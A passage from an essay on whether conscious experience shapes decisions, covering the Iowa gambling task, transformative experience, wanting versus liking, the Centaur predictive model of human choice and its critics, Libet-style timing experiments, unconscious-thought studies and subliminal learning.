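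Bechara and colleagues answered that their hypothesis mainly concerns how knowledge needs help from emotion to guide choice, rather than what players know and when. They pointed to the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. Maia and McClelland suggested instead that these patients have trouble unlearning an early preference for the $100 decks, which look better at the start because the big penalties come later. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah shuffled the cards to remove this early advantage, and patients with the same kind of brain damage then did about as well as healthy people. That is hard to explain if the patients lack a signal that the game requires. Bechara and colleagues think that unlearning a preference also takes an emotional signal, but Maia and McClelland cite evidence that the brain can do it without signals from the body.

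The dispute is less about feeling than it seems. Bechara and colleagues say that somatic markers can work unconsciously, and sweating in the fingers is not itself a feeling. Even if their hypothesis were fully confirmed, it would not show whether felt emotion guides choice. Maia and McClelland's result fits the access theory better, since people who chose well could usually report what they needed to know. But their study did not compare these players with others who had the same knowledge but were unaware of it.

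### Choices that nobody can value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives experience a different role in choice. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* she argues that some outcomes have a value that nobody can judge without having lived through them. Her main example is having a first child. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- To choose rationally, a person must compare how good the possible outcomes would be for her.
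- How good a life with a child would be for her depends partly on what it would be like to live it.
- She cannot know what it would be like until she has a child.
- So she cannot compare the outcomes in the way that rational choice requires.

The third step resembles the story of Mary, who had never seen red. Paul adds that becoming a parent may change what someone cares about, so that the person who lives with the choice has different preferences from the person who made it. She suggests that people could instead decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

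The woman's case is less extreme. She has never lived with the partly rigid back that fusing some of her vertebrae would give her, but she remembers life without pain.

An obvious reply to Paul is that people can ask others who have had the experience. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes treating the unknown value as one more uncertainty. Suppose that, after talking to other patients, the woman thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that life after surgery would be worth 80 to her and a 30 per cent chance that it would be worth 20. The expected value of surgery is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62, so she should prefer it to exercise if she values exercise at 60. Paul replies that someone who bases a major personal choice on other people's reports gives up deciding by her own view of her future. That is a real loss, but it doesn't make the calculation irrational.

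Paul's argument is about whether a choice is justified, and people often have children without meeting her standard. The argument helps explain choices mainly where people differ in what they have experienced. For example, someone who refuses a second operation because she remembers what recovering from the first was like has a reason that a first-time patient can't have in the same form.

### Wanting without liking

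Moncoucy and colleagues treat the feeling of pleasure as a primary source of motivation and of information about which goals are worth pursuing. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has found that wanting something and liking it depend on partly different brain systems. He and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if the researchers had not fed them, but they still licked their lips as healthy rats do when sugar water was put into their mouths. Electrical stimulation of another part of the brain made rats eat more without making them show more signs of enjoying the food.

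Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson explain addiction in a similar way, as a craving that grows even when the pleasure does not. Someone who takes opioids for back pain might end up badly wanting the next dose even though it no longer gives much relief. The pleasure or relief she gets would then do little to explain why she takes it.

Moncoucy and colleagues could reply that pleasure taught her to want the drug in the first place, or that the craving is an unpleasant feeling that she wants to end. Both replies are plausible for people with addictions, but they do less to explain why Berridge's hungry rats did nothing to get sugar that they apparently still liked. The rats are also limited evidence about experience, because lip-licking is a sign of liking that may not require felt pleasure. Berridge allows that wanting and liking can both occur without consciousness.

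### Whether the same work needs experience

Forti (2025), in *What is consciousness and what it is for*, complains that many proposed functions of consciousness leave out what experience is like, so something unconscious might be able to perform them. Workspace theory is open to this complaint. Baars took the idea partly from computer programs of the 1970s, such as the speech recogniser Hearsay-II, whose specialised modules posted possible interpretations on a shared "blackboard" for other modules to use. Nobody supposed that the program felt anything. Workspace theorists can answer that feeling is just the right kind of broadcast. In that case feeling does whatever the broadcast does, but it adds nothing further to an explanation of the woman's choice.

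Moncoucy and colleagues grant that the functions they assign to feeling could in principle run without it, as they would in a zombie. They regard this as only a logical possibility, and say that evolution would have had to take a different path for animals to do these things without feeling. This is a fair defence of a claim about how animals actually came to choose, but the claim still needs evidence that feelings affected which animals survived, beyond the effects of the brain activity that accompanied them.

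Animals may need some kind of awareness that machines don't. In *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025) point out that imagining a danger uses some of the same brain circuits as seeing one, and can set off the same fear. An animal that plans ahead must therefore distinguish what is happening from what it is only imagining, or it would flee from imagined dangers. Engineers can build a machine without these automatic reactions. Sritriratanarak and Garcia take no position on whether this awareness has to feel like anything, and a simple tag marking a scene as imaginary might be enough.

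Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, describe an artificial agent that must meet three competing needs to "survive" in a simple virtual world. It has no direct information about its own condition or its surroundings, so it estimates both from limited signals. It then gives priority to one need, depending on how pressing each is and what opportunities are nearby. As it acts, its confidence that it will survive rises and falls. Solms and colleagues think such changes in confidence are the physical basis of feeling.

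They also offer a reason why different needs feel different. An animal in a burning building might have overheating and suffocation both at 8 out of 10. If it tracked only the total, 16 out of 20, it could halve that total by getting away from the flames and still suffocate, so it has to track each need separately. This complicates the idea of valence as a common scale, although the agent does eventually rank its possible actions by a single number. But separate quantities don't have to feel different, since a car also tracks fuel and engine temperature on separate gauges.

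Solms and colleagues borrow a test for signs of feeling from animal research. Zebrafish return to places where they have had cocaine, even though it doesn't feed them and they have no instinct to seek it. Many scientists infer that the fish enjoyed it. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would likewise keep returning to a place with signals that used to predict that a need was about to be met, even after those signals had become misleading. They report no results from such an experiment. They also say that passing the test would not by itself show that the agent feels anything, because an unfeeling agent with a faulty sensor could pass it too. They would instead judge by the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

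In the mechanism Solms and colleagues describe, a shortage that threatens the agent is bad from the agent's point of view and doesn't matter to the rest of the universe, so the agent's states are subjective in a limited sense. They infer too quickly from this that there must be something it is like to be such a system. A robot vacuum cleaner also works from its own incomplete map and heads for the charger when its battery runs low. Their agent has more needs and a more elaborate way of choosing between them, but it isn't clear why that should produce feeling.

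Suppose the agent behaves as the researchers predict. Its program is deterministic, so they could trace every choice to its code and the signals it received. If the agent feels nothing, signals of good and bad can guide choices without experience, in practice as well as in logic. If it does feel something, the feeling is either part of the computation that already explains its choices or a by-product of it. The agent would return to the same place whether or not it felt anything.

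## Whether predicting a choice amounts to explaining it

A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm but doesn't explain it, because low air pressure causes both the storm and the reading. Forcing the needle down would not make it rain, so by the difference-making test the reading is not a cause. The pain score in the woman's file may be similar, since correcting a clerk's mistake in it would improve the prediction of her choice without changing the choice.

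Behaviourists knew that predicting behaviour differs from explaining it. Watson wanted to control behaviour as well as predict it, whereas a barometer can only help predict the weather. In the experiments behind the matching law, changing the rewards changed the animals' choices, which is evidence about causes. The dispute here is over the stronger claim that once observable facts are enough to predict a choice, nothing is left to explain.

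In 1981 Ned Block described an imaginary machine to challenge a similar claim, that anything able to hold a sensible conversation must be intelligent. Programmers write out and store every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour of typing. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It would answer as sensibly as a person, but only because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

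Nobody could build this machine. Even a table covering only 100 yes-or-no questions, with an entry for a person's next answer after each possible sequence of earlier answers, would need 2^100 − 1 entries, more than 10^30. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle.

Suppose a table like this covered every situation in which the woman might choose a treatment. We could then look up what she would have done if her scan had been clear or the waiting list shorter. That is part of an explanation, because it shows how her choice depends on her circumstances. But the table leaves out how she gets from the circumstances to the choice, and two people who reasoned differently could have identical tables.

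### A model trained on ten million choices

No real model can store an answer for every situation, so it has to pick up regularities. The most ambitious attempt so far is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took Llama, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, and trained it further on about 10.7 million choices that some 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They described every experiment in ordinary English. A transcript might explain a game with two slot machines, then list which machine a participant chose each time and how many points she won. They trained the model only to predict what participants chose.

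The researchers scored each prediction as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. A probability of 0.8 scores 0.22 and a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, so lower scores are better.

The researchers first tested Centaur on the 10 per cent of participants they had left out of the training. It scored 0.44 on average (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These specialised models included a version of prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. It typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, while the specialised models gave about 57 per cent.

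The researchers then tried experiments that were not in the training data:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The first test took a game from Centaur's training data, in which spaceships look for treasure, and replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The second used a game with three slot machines, whereas the training data included only games with two or with more than three. The third used logic problems based on a law school admission test, and the training data contained none. People are more predictable in some tasks than in others, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

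Centaur also helped to predict how long people took to respond, and its internal states predicted activity in brain scans better than Llama's did. So it isn't much like Block's machine, which could answer a question about magic carpets only if a programmer had stored an answer. Centaur must have learned regularities in how people choose, but they are spread over a huge number of parameters, and nobody can identify them just by looking at those parameters.

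### From a black box to a readable rule

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to look for an explanation. In an earlier experiment, participants had chosen between two products, each of which four experts had rated good or bad. The experts were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to explain what the participants were doing. It suggested that they chose the product with more good ratings and, if there was a tie, followed the most reliable expert.

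The researchers turned this rule into a formal model and compared it with others using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises a model for each adjustable parameter. Lower scores are again better. The rule scored 181.7, better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur's 72.5. The choices evidently contained a pattern that the rule did not capture.

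To find it, the researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In one, the first and fourth experts liked product A, while the second, third and fourth liked product B. The rule picks B by three ratings to two. The participant picked A, which the most reliable expert had favoured. The other cases were similar, so they replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average of both considerations. The revised model scored 71.7.

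The revised rule fitted about as well as Centaur, and anyone can understand it. It implies that a reliable expert can outweigh a majority, and that the participant would have switched to B if this expert had. Centaur could probably have forecast the switch too, but without giving a reason. It did show the researchers that there was something left to explain and where to look. They changed the rule after seeing which choices it got wrong, so the rule still needs a test on new choices.

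Theories can also improve predictions. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) started from a theory that people choose between gambles by combining each gamble's average payoff with a few imagined outcomes, which are sometimes too pessimistic. The researchers fed the theory's forecasts and main components into a machine-learning program, which learned to correct the forecasts. This combination won an open competition to predict people's choices and did better than neural networks trained on large amounts of data.

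The result counts against the view that enough data makes theories of choice unnecessary. It doesn't prove that the theory is true, though, because false assumptions can also give accurate predictions. Sailors, for example, can navigate by assuming that the stars go round the earth.

### What the critics found

Several psychologists think we can learn little about the human mind from Centaur. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, complain that it lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition and so behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (O'Grady, *Science*, 2025) describes two of their tests. In a test of short-term memory, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. With a suitable prompt, it produced reaction times of one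 millisecond. Jeffrey Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time although they work quite differently.

Centaur can recall more digits than people can because the whole list stays in the text it processes. But a theory of memory ought to explain why people are limited to about seven. A model without that limit can predict people's behaviour well in experiments that don't strain their memory and still be a very poor model of how they remember.

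*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that a theory should also rule things out. No serious theory of memory is compatible with people remembering long lists better than short ones, but the method that produced Centaur could have fitted data showing that pattern. This is a fair criticism of the method, though the finished model does not predict all behaviour equally well. In one of Binz's tests, Centaur predicted human responses in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but those of an artificial agent with matching statistics with only 35 per cent.

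Other critics suspect that Centaur ignores the task and relies on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to press the same key twice. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it could beat specialised models even with no description of a task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the input in three ways, using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best:

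- They removed the instructions and kept the record of what happened.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur's predictions got worse in every condition. It still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks when given only the choices, and on all four when given no instructions or told to answer "J". Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

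The test with the misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rest of the transcript still showed a participant pressing other keys and earning points for it. A sensible observer predicting that participant's next choice would also disregard an instruction the participant was plainly not following. The condition with only the choices is harder to explain away. Centaur had no information about what the options were, so its success on two tasks must have come from the sequence of choices itself, much as one can forecast tomorrow's weather fairly well by assuming it will be like today's.

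This kind of shortcut doesn't seem to account for most of what such models do. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on the same data and tested eight of them on 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived when they took information away:

R = (ln k − score with altered input)/(ln k − score with full input)

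Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score for guessing. With two options, guessing scores 0.69. If a model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.48, R would be 0.21/0.25, or 0.84.

That was the average when they removed the instructions, so the models lost little. When they kept the layout of each trial but replaced the details of what participants saw and were told with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", R fell to −0.12. With only the history of choices, it was −0.26. A negative value means that the models did worse than guessing, so the strange input may have distorted their predictions as well as removing information. Even so, the models clearly depend on the content of the experiments. Oh and Gobet still deny that this makes the models theories of cognition. They would use them to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and therefore how much a theory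 still has to account for.

According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur's creators did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's findings before the article was published. But two of them, Binz and Schulz, have since built a model closer to what the critics wanted. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) describes this model, CORE, which combines principles that psychologists had already proposed separately. CORE has several layers of memory. Each layer predicts its input from its existing memories, stores the difference between the prediction and the actual input, and forgets at a rate that depends on the context.

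CORE predicted new choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, with roughly a hundred-thousandth as many parameters. It also learned from fewer choices, about 7 million from 137 experiments. Binz and Schulz describe a good fit to human choices as necessary but not sufficient, so they also ran CORE through the experiments on its own. It reproduced 50 of 67 effects reported in the original studies. A version without forgetting reproduced 42, and a single-layer version reproduced 22.

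These comparisons show which parts the model needs. They are indirect evidence about people, who might produce the same effects in some other way. But psychologists can test the claim that people forget faster when the context changes.

### Models that agree until something changes

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a good predictor that gets the process wrong. A player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. For the first 50 rounds, one machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Then the odds swap without warning, and after a few losses most people change machines.

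One simple rule predicts that a player will repeat their last choice. If the player picks the first machine for 55 rounds and the second for the next 45, the rule gets 98 of 99 predictions right. Its only error is at the switch, which is what the experiment was meant to study. If the same rule were used to play the game, it would never switch from the first machine.

Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play, feeding its own choices back to it. It adapted only weakly when the odds swapped, and in some runs it never changed machines. Llama, without the extra training, predicted choices less well but played more like the simulated learner used for comparison. In another game, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Centaur did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike play in that same game, but a model can match people on one measure of behaviour and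 not on another. Binz's team compared total winnings and a measure of exploration, while Namazova's team looked at how often Centaur made the best choice as the rounds went by.

The same problem can arise with patients. Suppose a hospital has records for 200 patients. Surgeons advised an operation for all 100 patients with high pain scores, and 80 of those patients chose one. They advised exercise for the other 100, who had low scores, and 10 of those patients chose an operation. One model predicts choices from pain scores and another from the surgeon's advice. Both forecast an 80 per cent chance of surgery for the first group and 10 per cent for the second, so these records cannot distinguish between the models.

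Suppose that surgeons toss a coin to decide what to advise the next 200 patients with high scores. The first model predicts that 80 out of every 100 will choose surgery, whatever the advice. The second predicts that surgery will be chosen by 80 of the 100 who hear "operate" and 10 of the 100 who hear "exercise". If the real numbers turned out to be 80 and 45, the advice would affect the choice but could not fully account for it. Tossing a coin removes the link between advice and pain that made the old records useless for this question.

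Matching behaviour can also leave open how a model itself works. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of a learning task used to test Centaur. Some of them fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, without special training on the task. If different systems pass the same test, passing it can't show which of them works like a person.

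Someone who cares only about prediction can reasonably reply that these examples show that some models predict badly in new situations, and that the remedy is to predict better. A model that correctly predicted people's choices after every possible change to their situation would pass every test described so far.

Such a model, like the imaginary table of the woman's choices, would explain how choices depend on situations. That would be a great achievement, and Gul and Pesendorfer might want nothing more from economics. But it would not cover changes inside the person. The flies that lost a dopamine receptor faced the same odours and rewards as ordinary flies but chose differently. To predict that difference, a model has to include something about what happens between the situation and the choice, which means it has begun to describe a mechanism.

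### What each claim needs as evidence

Language models complicate the question because they can give reasons as well as predictions. A model given the woman's file could predict that she will choose surgery and cite her dread of another year of pain as the reason. Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that such a system may be doing up to three different things, and that success at one is not evidence of success at the others.

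The evidence for the forecast is the model's accuracy on patients it has not seen. Wang calls the sentence about dread a rationale. Readers can judge whether it is clear, plausible and consistent with what psychologists know. But a program told only that the woman chose surgery could have written the same sentence, and it might satisfy her surgeon just as well. Even if she agreed with the sentence, it could still be wrong, because people can be mistaken about why they chose.

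An account of a person's choice explains it only if it identifies something that produced or shaped the choice. Wang asks researchers to specify what that is, and then to look for evidence using tests that a merely plausible story would probably fail. DeepSeek-R1's two-step rule was a rationale when the model first produced it, and became a candidate explanation when researchers made it precise enough for particular choices to contradict it.

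Someone who refuses a coin toss to win or lose $10 might especially dislike losing money, or she might dislike any uncertainty about how much she ends up with. A language model could write a convincing paragraph for either explanation. To test them, an experimenter could give one group $10 each and offer them a toss to win or lose $10. A second group could choose between $10 for certain and a toss for $20 or nothing. In both groups, people who decline the toss end up with $10, and people who accept it end up with $20 or nothing. If more people decline when they could lose money they already have, a dislike of uncertain final amounts can't be the full explanation.

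Other claims need other evidence. Eye movements could help show whether people attend to one feature of an option, and response times could help test whether they are adding up evidence. Wang doesn't offer a general theory of explanation, and would claim any success only for the task and population that researchers had tested.

This demanding standard applies to readable models as much as to language models. The revised rule about expert ratings fits people's choices, but so might another rule that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers could test the rule by changing how reliable the experts are and seeing whether people's choices shift as it predicts. A readable model is easier to test in this way, but it can still be wrong.

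### A mechanism need not be conscious

These arguments show that a model can predict choices and still miss what produces them. Someone defending a role for consciousness would also need to show that what the model misses is conscious. The critics mostly found that Centaur lacked things like a limited memory and a proper response to changing rewards, which a program could have without being conscious.

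Orr and colleagues think Centaur fails the criterion of self-awareness because it can't reflect on its own operations. This is one of twelve criteria that the psychologist Allen Newell proposed for theories of the mind. But they mainly criticize Centaur for lacking any proposed mechanisms of cognition. They prefer the theories ACT-R and Soar, which are computer models of processes such as memory and learning.

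The participant who followed the most reliable expert may have thought carefully about the ratings, or the answer may just have seemed right to her. The revised rule fits her choice equally well either way.

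## Whether being aware of something changes what people choose

The obvious way to test whether awareness affects choices is to give two groups the same information, make only one group aware of it, and compare what they choose. This is hard to do, and most of the famous experiments did something else. Benjamin Libet timed when people became aware of an intention. Ap Dijksterhuis distracted people from a choice they had just read about. Other psychologists asked people to make plans. Only researchers who show people words and symbols they can't consciously see try to change awareness itself.

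### Libet's clock

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tested whether people become aware of wanting to move before or after their brains start preparing the movement. They studied six college students, but could use little of the data from one of them. The students watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt the urge. They then recalled where the spot had been when they first became aware of the urge. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that can begin a second or more before a voluntary movement. The researchers could measure it only by averaging 40 movements at a time.

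When students said that all 40 movements had been spontaneous, the brain's readiness potential began an average of 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active. By their own reports, the students first wanted to move only 192 milliseconds before it did. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act unconsciously, although Libet thought people might still have time to veto it.

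The students' timing was not very accurate. They reported a weak pulse on the hand 47 milliseconds too early on average, and said they had moved 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Correcting for the first error puts the urge at about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which makes the gap longer.

A bigger worry is that people may partly infer when they wanted to move. Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*, describe two later experiments that varied what people timed first. People who timed their movements first gave answers like those of Libet's students. Those who timed their intentions first placed the intention and the awareness of moving about equally far ahead of the movement.

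Braun and colleagues found 43 studies of this kind, with 804 participants, but only six measured Libet's interval between the start of brain activity and the reported intention. In those six, the brain activity began 479 milliseconds before the reported intention on average. They estimate that a similar study would find a gap of between 116 and 842 milliseconds. The order of events has held up, but the length of the gap is very uncertain. The measured gap also depends on how researchers decide when the brain activity begins. In *Lost in time* (2015), a replication, one method put one participant's intention before the brain activity.

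### Noise that looks like preparation

The start of the readiness potential may not be a decision at all. In Libet's task, people have a reason to move at some point but no reason to choose any particular moment. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the brain picks the moment with the kind of accumulator it uses to weigh evidence, fed mostly by its own random activity. The running total x changes by

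dx = (I − kx) dt + s dW

Here, I is a weak, constant push from the instruction to move, k is the rate at which the total leaks away, and s dW is the noise. Without noise, the total would settle at I/k, which is 0.2 if I is 0.1 and k is 0.5. If the threshold is 0.3, the person moves only when a run of upward noise raises the total to that level.

On this account, the slow build-up comes from how researchers average their data. They always look back from a movement, and a movement always follows an upward run. Similarly, if someone took every share whose price had just risen to £10 and averaged the prices over the preceding weeks, they would see a smooth climb even if each price had been moving at random.

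Schurger and colleagues chose the model's parameters to match how long people waited before moving. With the same parameters, the model also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential very closely. The researchers then added unpredictable clicks that told people to press a button at once, to test a new prediction that responses would be quick if the total was already high. The quickest third of responses did follow a drift in voltage that began before the click, when nobody could have been preparing for it.

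That was an impressive success, but other models can also produce the shape of the potential. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* describes the evidence for random fluctuations as still only indirect. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), however, found in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* that brain recordings became more alike from trial to trial before people chose to skip a wait than before they skipped it on instruction. This suggests a consistent process of preparation.

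If the noise account is right, the decision to move occurs only when the total reaches the threshold, roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement. People report feeling the urge at about that time, so awareness need not come after the decision.

In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) looked for a link between the readiness potential and awareness without using a clock. People pressed a key whenever they liked after about three seconds, unless a tone told them to stop and say whether they had already been preparing to press. In the 20 people analysed, the potential before the tone was no stronger when they said yes than when they said no. The potential was present when they pressed the key anyway within a fifth of a second of the tone, presumably because it was too late to stop. Some earlier studies had linked the potential to awareness, and Gavenas and colleagues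 reproduced that link when they counted these failed stops as "yes" answers. Their result fits the noise account, but it would also fit an unconscious decision that people learn about later.

### Choices with something at stake

*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared arbitrary key presses with choices that had consequences. The 18 participants saw the names of two charities at a time. In some blocks, they chose which charity should get $1,000. In others, both charities got $500 whichever key they pressed. Participants took 2.33 seconds on average when their choice mattered and 0.99 seconds when it didn't. Their choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time when the choice mattered, compared with 52 per cent when it didn't.

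A clear readiness potential came before the arbitrary key presses, but the researchers found none distinguishable from zero before the choices that mattered. Because it is hard to prove that something is absent, they used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. A value of 1 favours neither. Their first analysis gave 0.47 for difficult choices between charities and 0.97 for easy ones, which is inconclusive. Measuring the potential against a later baseline gave 0.33, meaning the data were about three times as likely if there was no potential.

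This result makes it risky to draw conclusions about a choice like the woman's operation from wrist movements. But it doesn't show that awareness guided the donations, because an unconscious comparison of the charities might not produce a readiness potential either.

### When people feel that they have decided

In *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, Kang, Petzschner and colleagues (2017) had five people watch moving dots for up to 0.8 seconds, judge whether the dots were going left or right, and then set a clock hand to the moment they felt they had decided. If people become aware of a decision when the evidence reaches a threshold, these reported times should behave like response times. They should then predict how often each person was right, even though the clock settings do not record whether any answer was correct.

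For one participant, the clock settings implied a threshold of 0.62 and a drift of 40.4 times the strength of the motion. When 3 per cent of the dots move together, the drift is about 1.2. Ignoring a slight bias to one side, the formula for accuracy in the drift diffusion model gives

1/(1 + e^(−2 × 0.62 × 1.2)) = 0.82

so this person should be right 82 per cent of the time. Predictions made in this way matched the actual choices well for four of the five people. For the fifth they failed.

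The sample is tiny, but the test was demanding. When Kang and colleagues distorted the reported times even modestly, the predictions became much worse. This suggests that people can report fairly accurately when they made up their minds. If awareness arrives as the evidence reaches the threshold, it probably comes too late to influence that judgement. It could still influence what the person does next, such as whether they keep looking or change their answer.

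### Why an earlier brain event settles little

Suppose that unconscious brain activity really does start before every conscious intention. This is what one would expect if the intention has causes. The activity could lead to the movement in two ways:

- Chain: brain activity → conscious intention → movement
- Fork: brain activity → conscious intention, and separately brain activity → movement

Earlier brain activity might cause the intention, which then helps cause the movement (a chain), or it might cause both separately, with the intention having no effect on the movement (a fork). Libet's clock readings would be the same in either case. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to stop the intention, or stop it from becoming conscious, without changing the earlier activity. Mathieson's point that a cause can have causes of its own also applies to the veto, which some psychologists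 dismiss because unconscious processes produced it.

Early brain activity also leaves a lot undecided. Mathieson reports that researchers used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, up to ten seconds before those people consciously decided. The predictions were right only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and a slight early leaning towards one button could explain that.

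Before the first trial, Libet's students had consciously agreed to flex their wrists. *The performance of mind* (2026) argues that this agreement was the real decision, and that only their awareness of exactly when they would carry it out came late. Likewise, a woman might decide on Monday to ring the hospital and on Tuesday find herself reaching for the phone without making a new decision.

### Choosing while distracted

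In 2006 Dijksterhuis and his colleagues reported that people make better complex choices if they don't think about them. Students read about four cars, one of which had mostly good features. Some then thought about the cars for four minutes and others solved anagrams. With four facts about each car, the students who had thought about the cars did better. With twelve facts, roughly 60 per cent of those who had solved anagrams picked the best car, compared with about 25 per cent of those who had thought about the cars. Dijksterhuis inferred that unconscious thought can handle far more information than conscious thought, though each group had only about 20 people.

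In *Similar Effects for Resting State and Unconscious Thought*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2018) gave 120 students 48 facts about four jobs, one fact at a time. After four minutes of anagrams, 77 per cent chose the best job, compared with 53 per cent after four minutes of thought. People who rested with their eyes closed did best, at 80 per cent. The differences across the four groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). On a more sensitive measure, how much higher people rated the best job than the worst, those who had thought about the jobs did clearly worse.

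Other laboratories have often failed to find the effect. *What Should Be the Roles of Conscious States and Brain States* lists three critical sets of experiments from 2009 alone. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues published a replication with 399 participants, far more than in the earlier studies, and found no advantage for distraction. They also combined the results of 61 comparisons. The advantage appeared mainly in small studies, and they found no reliable support for it after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

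Even where distraction does help, unconscious thought may not be the reason. People can form an opinion of each job as they read. Four minutes later they have forgotten many of the 48 facts, and those who go over the facts they still remember may abandon a good first impression that people who were resting or doing anagrams would keep.

According to *Unconscious thought and deliberation without attention* (2014), Dijksterhuis claims that the unconscious mind is good at weighing how much each feature matters, but his experiments count the option with the most good features as the "best", regardless of how much each one matters. The article also raises the question of whether a doctor with a difficult case should lean back for a few minutes and let the unconscious make the diagnosis.

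In any case, these experiments don't test whether people can choose using facts they are unaware of. Everyone read the facts consciously, and the experimenters varied only whether people kept thinking about them afterwards. If distraction had worked, it would have shown that the woman could stop thinking about her options after reading the leaflets, but not that she could skip reading them.

### Proving that someone is unaware

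Claims about unconscious influence depend on showing that people really were unaware. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks set out four requirements for this in a 2014 review of research on decisions:

- Reliability: nothing that leaves the choice itself unchanged, such as a wish to please the experimenter, should change the answers about awareness.
- Relevance: the questions should ask about the information that actually guided the choice, which may not be what the experimenter had in mind.
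- Immediacy: the experimenter should ask during the choice or very soon afterwards, before people forget.
- Sensitivity: people should get as much help in retrieving what they know as they had when they chose.

They applied these standards to three large bodies of research and found no convincing evidence of unconscious influence in any of them. The first was the work on distraction. The second was the work on the Iowa gambling task, where the first experimenters' broad questions had missed much of what players knew. The third was the work on how people learn to make predictions from several uncertain signs. In one such task, people predict rain or sunshine from patterns on cards, and they improve even though many can't explain how. When David Lagnado and colleagues asked people during the task how much they were relying on each card, the answers fitted people's predictions well.

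Newell and Shanks were right that many researchers had accepted weak evidence of unawareness. But their standards can lead researchers to overestimate awareness. A detailed question may prompt someone to notice a pattern for the first time, or to work out from her own choices what must have guided them. Passing a sensitive test of awareness therefore shows that a person has the knowledge, but not that her awareness of it affected the choice.

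### Learning from symbols that people cannot see

An experimenter can make a word or symbol invisible by flashing it for a few hundredths of a second between two meaningless patterns. In 2008 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues reported that 20 people had learned from symbols hidden this way. After each symbol, they could press a key or hold back. Pressing won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another and had no effect after a third, while holding back was always safe. They came to press more often after the winning symbol than after the losing one, although they seemed unable to tell the symbols apart in a separate test.

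This would mean that people can learn what to choose from something they have never consciously seen. Lina Skora and colleagues repeated the experiment in a study published in 2023. Using the original method, they also found apparent learning, but an additional check did not show that all the participants had been unaware of the symbols. In a second experiment, they adjusted the display for each person, asked about awareness after every trial and left out the trials in which people had seen something. This time the evidence favoured no learning. In experiments published in 2021, they had also found that people learned from symbols they could see but not from ones they couldn't.

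Stricter checks matter because a short test easily misses weak awareness. An experimenter who takes a score of ten or less out of twenty as proof of unawareness will wrongly classify as unaware about a quarter of the people who can identify a symbol 60 per cent of the time.

However, the failures can be explained without awareness. Hiding a symbol more thoroughly also weakens the brain's response to it. Perhaps people need a strong signal to learn, and awareness simply comes with strong signals.

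### How far an unseen word can reach

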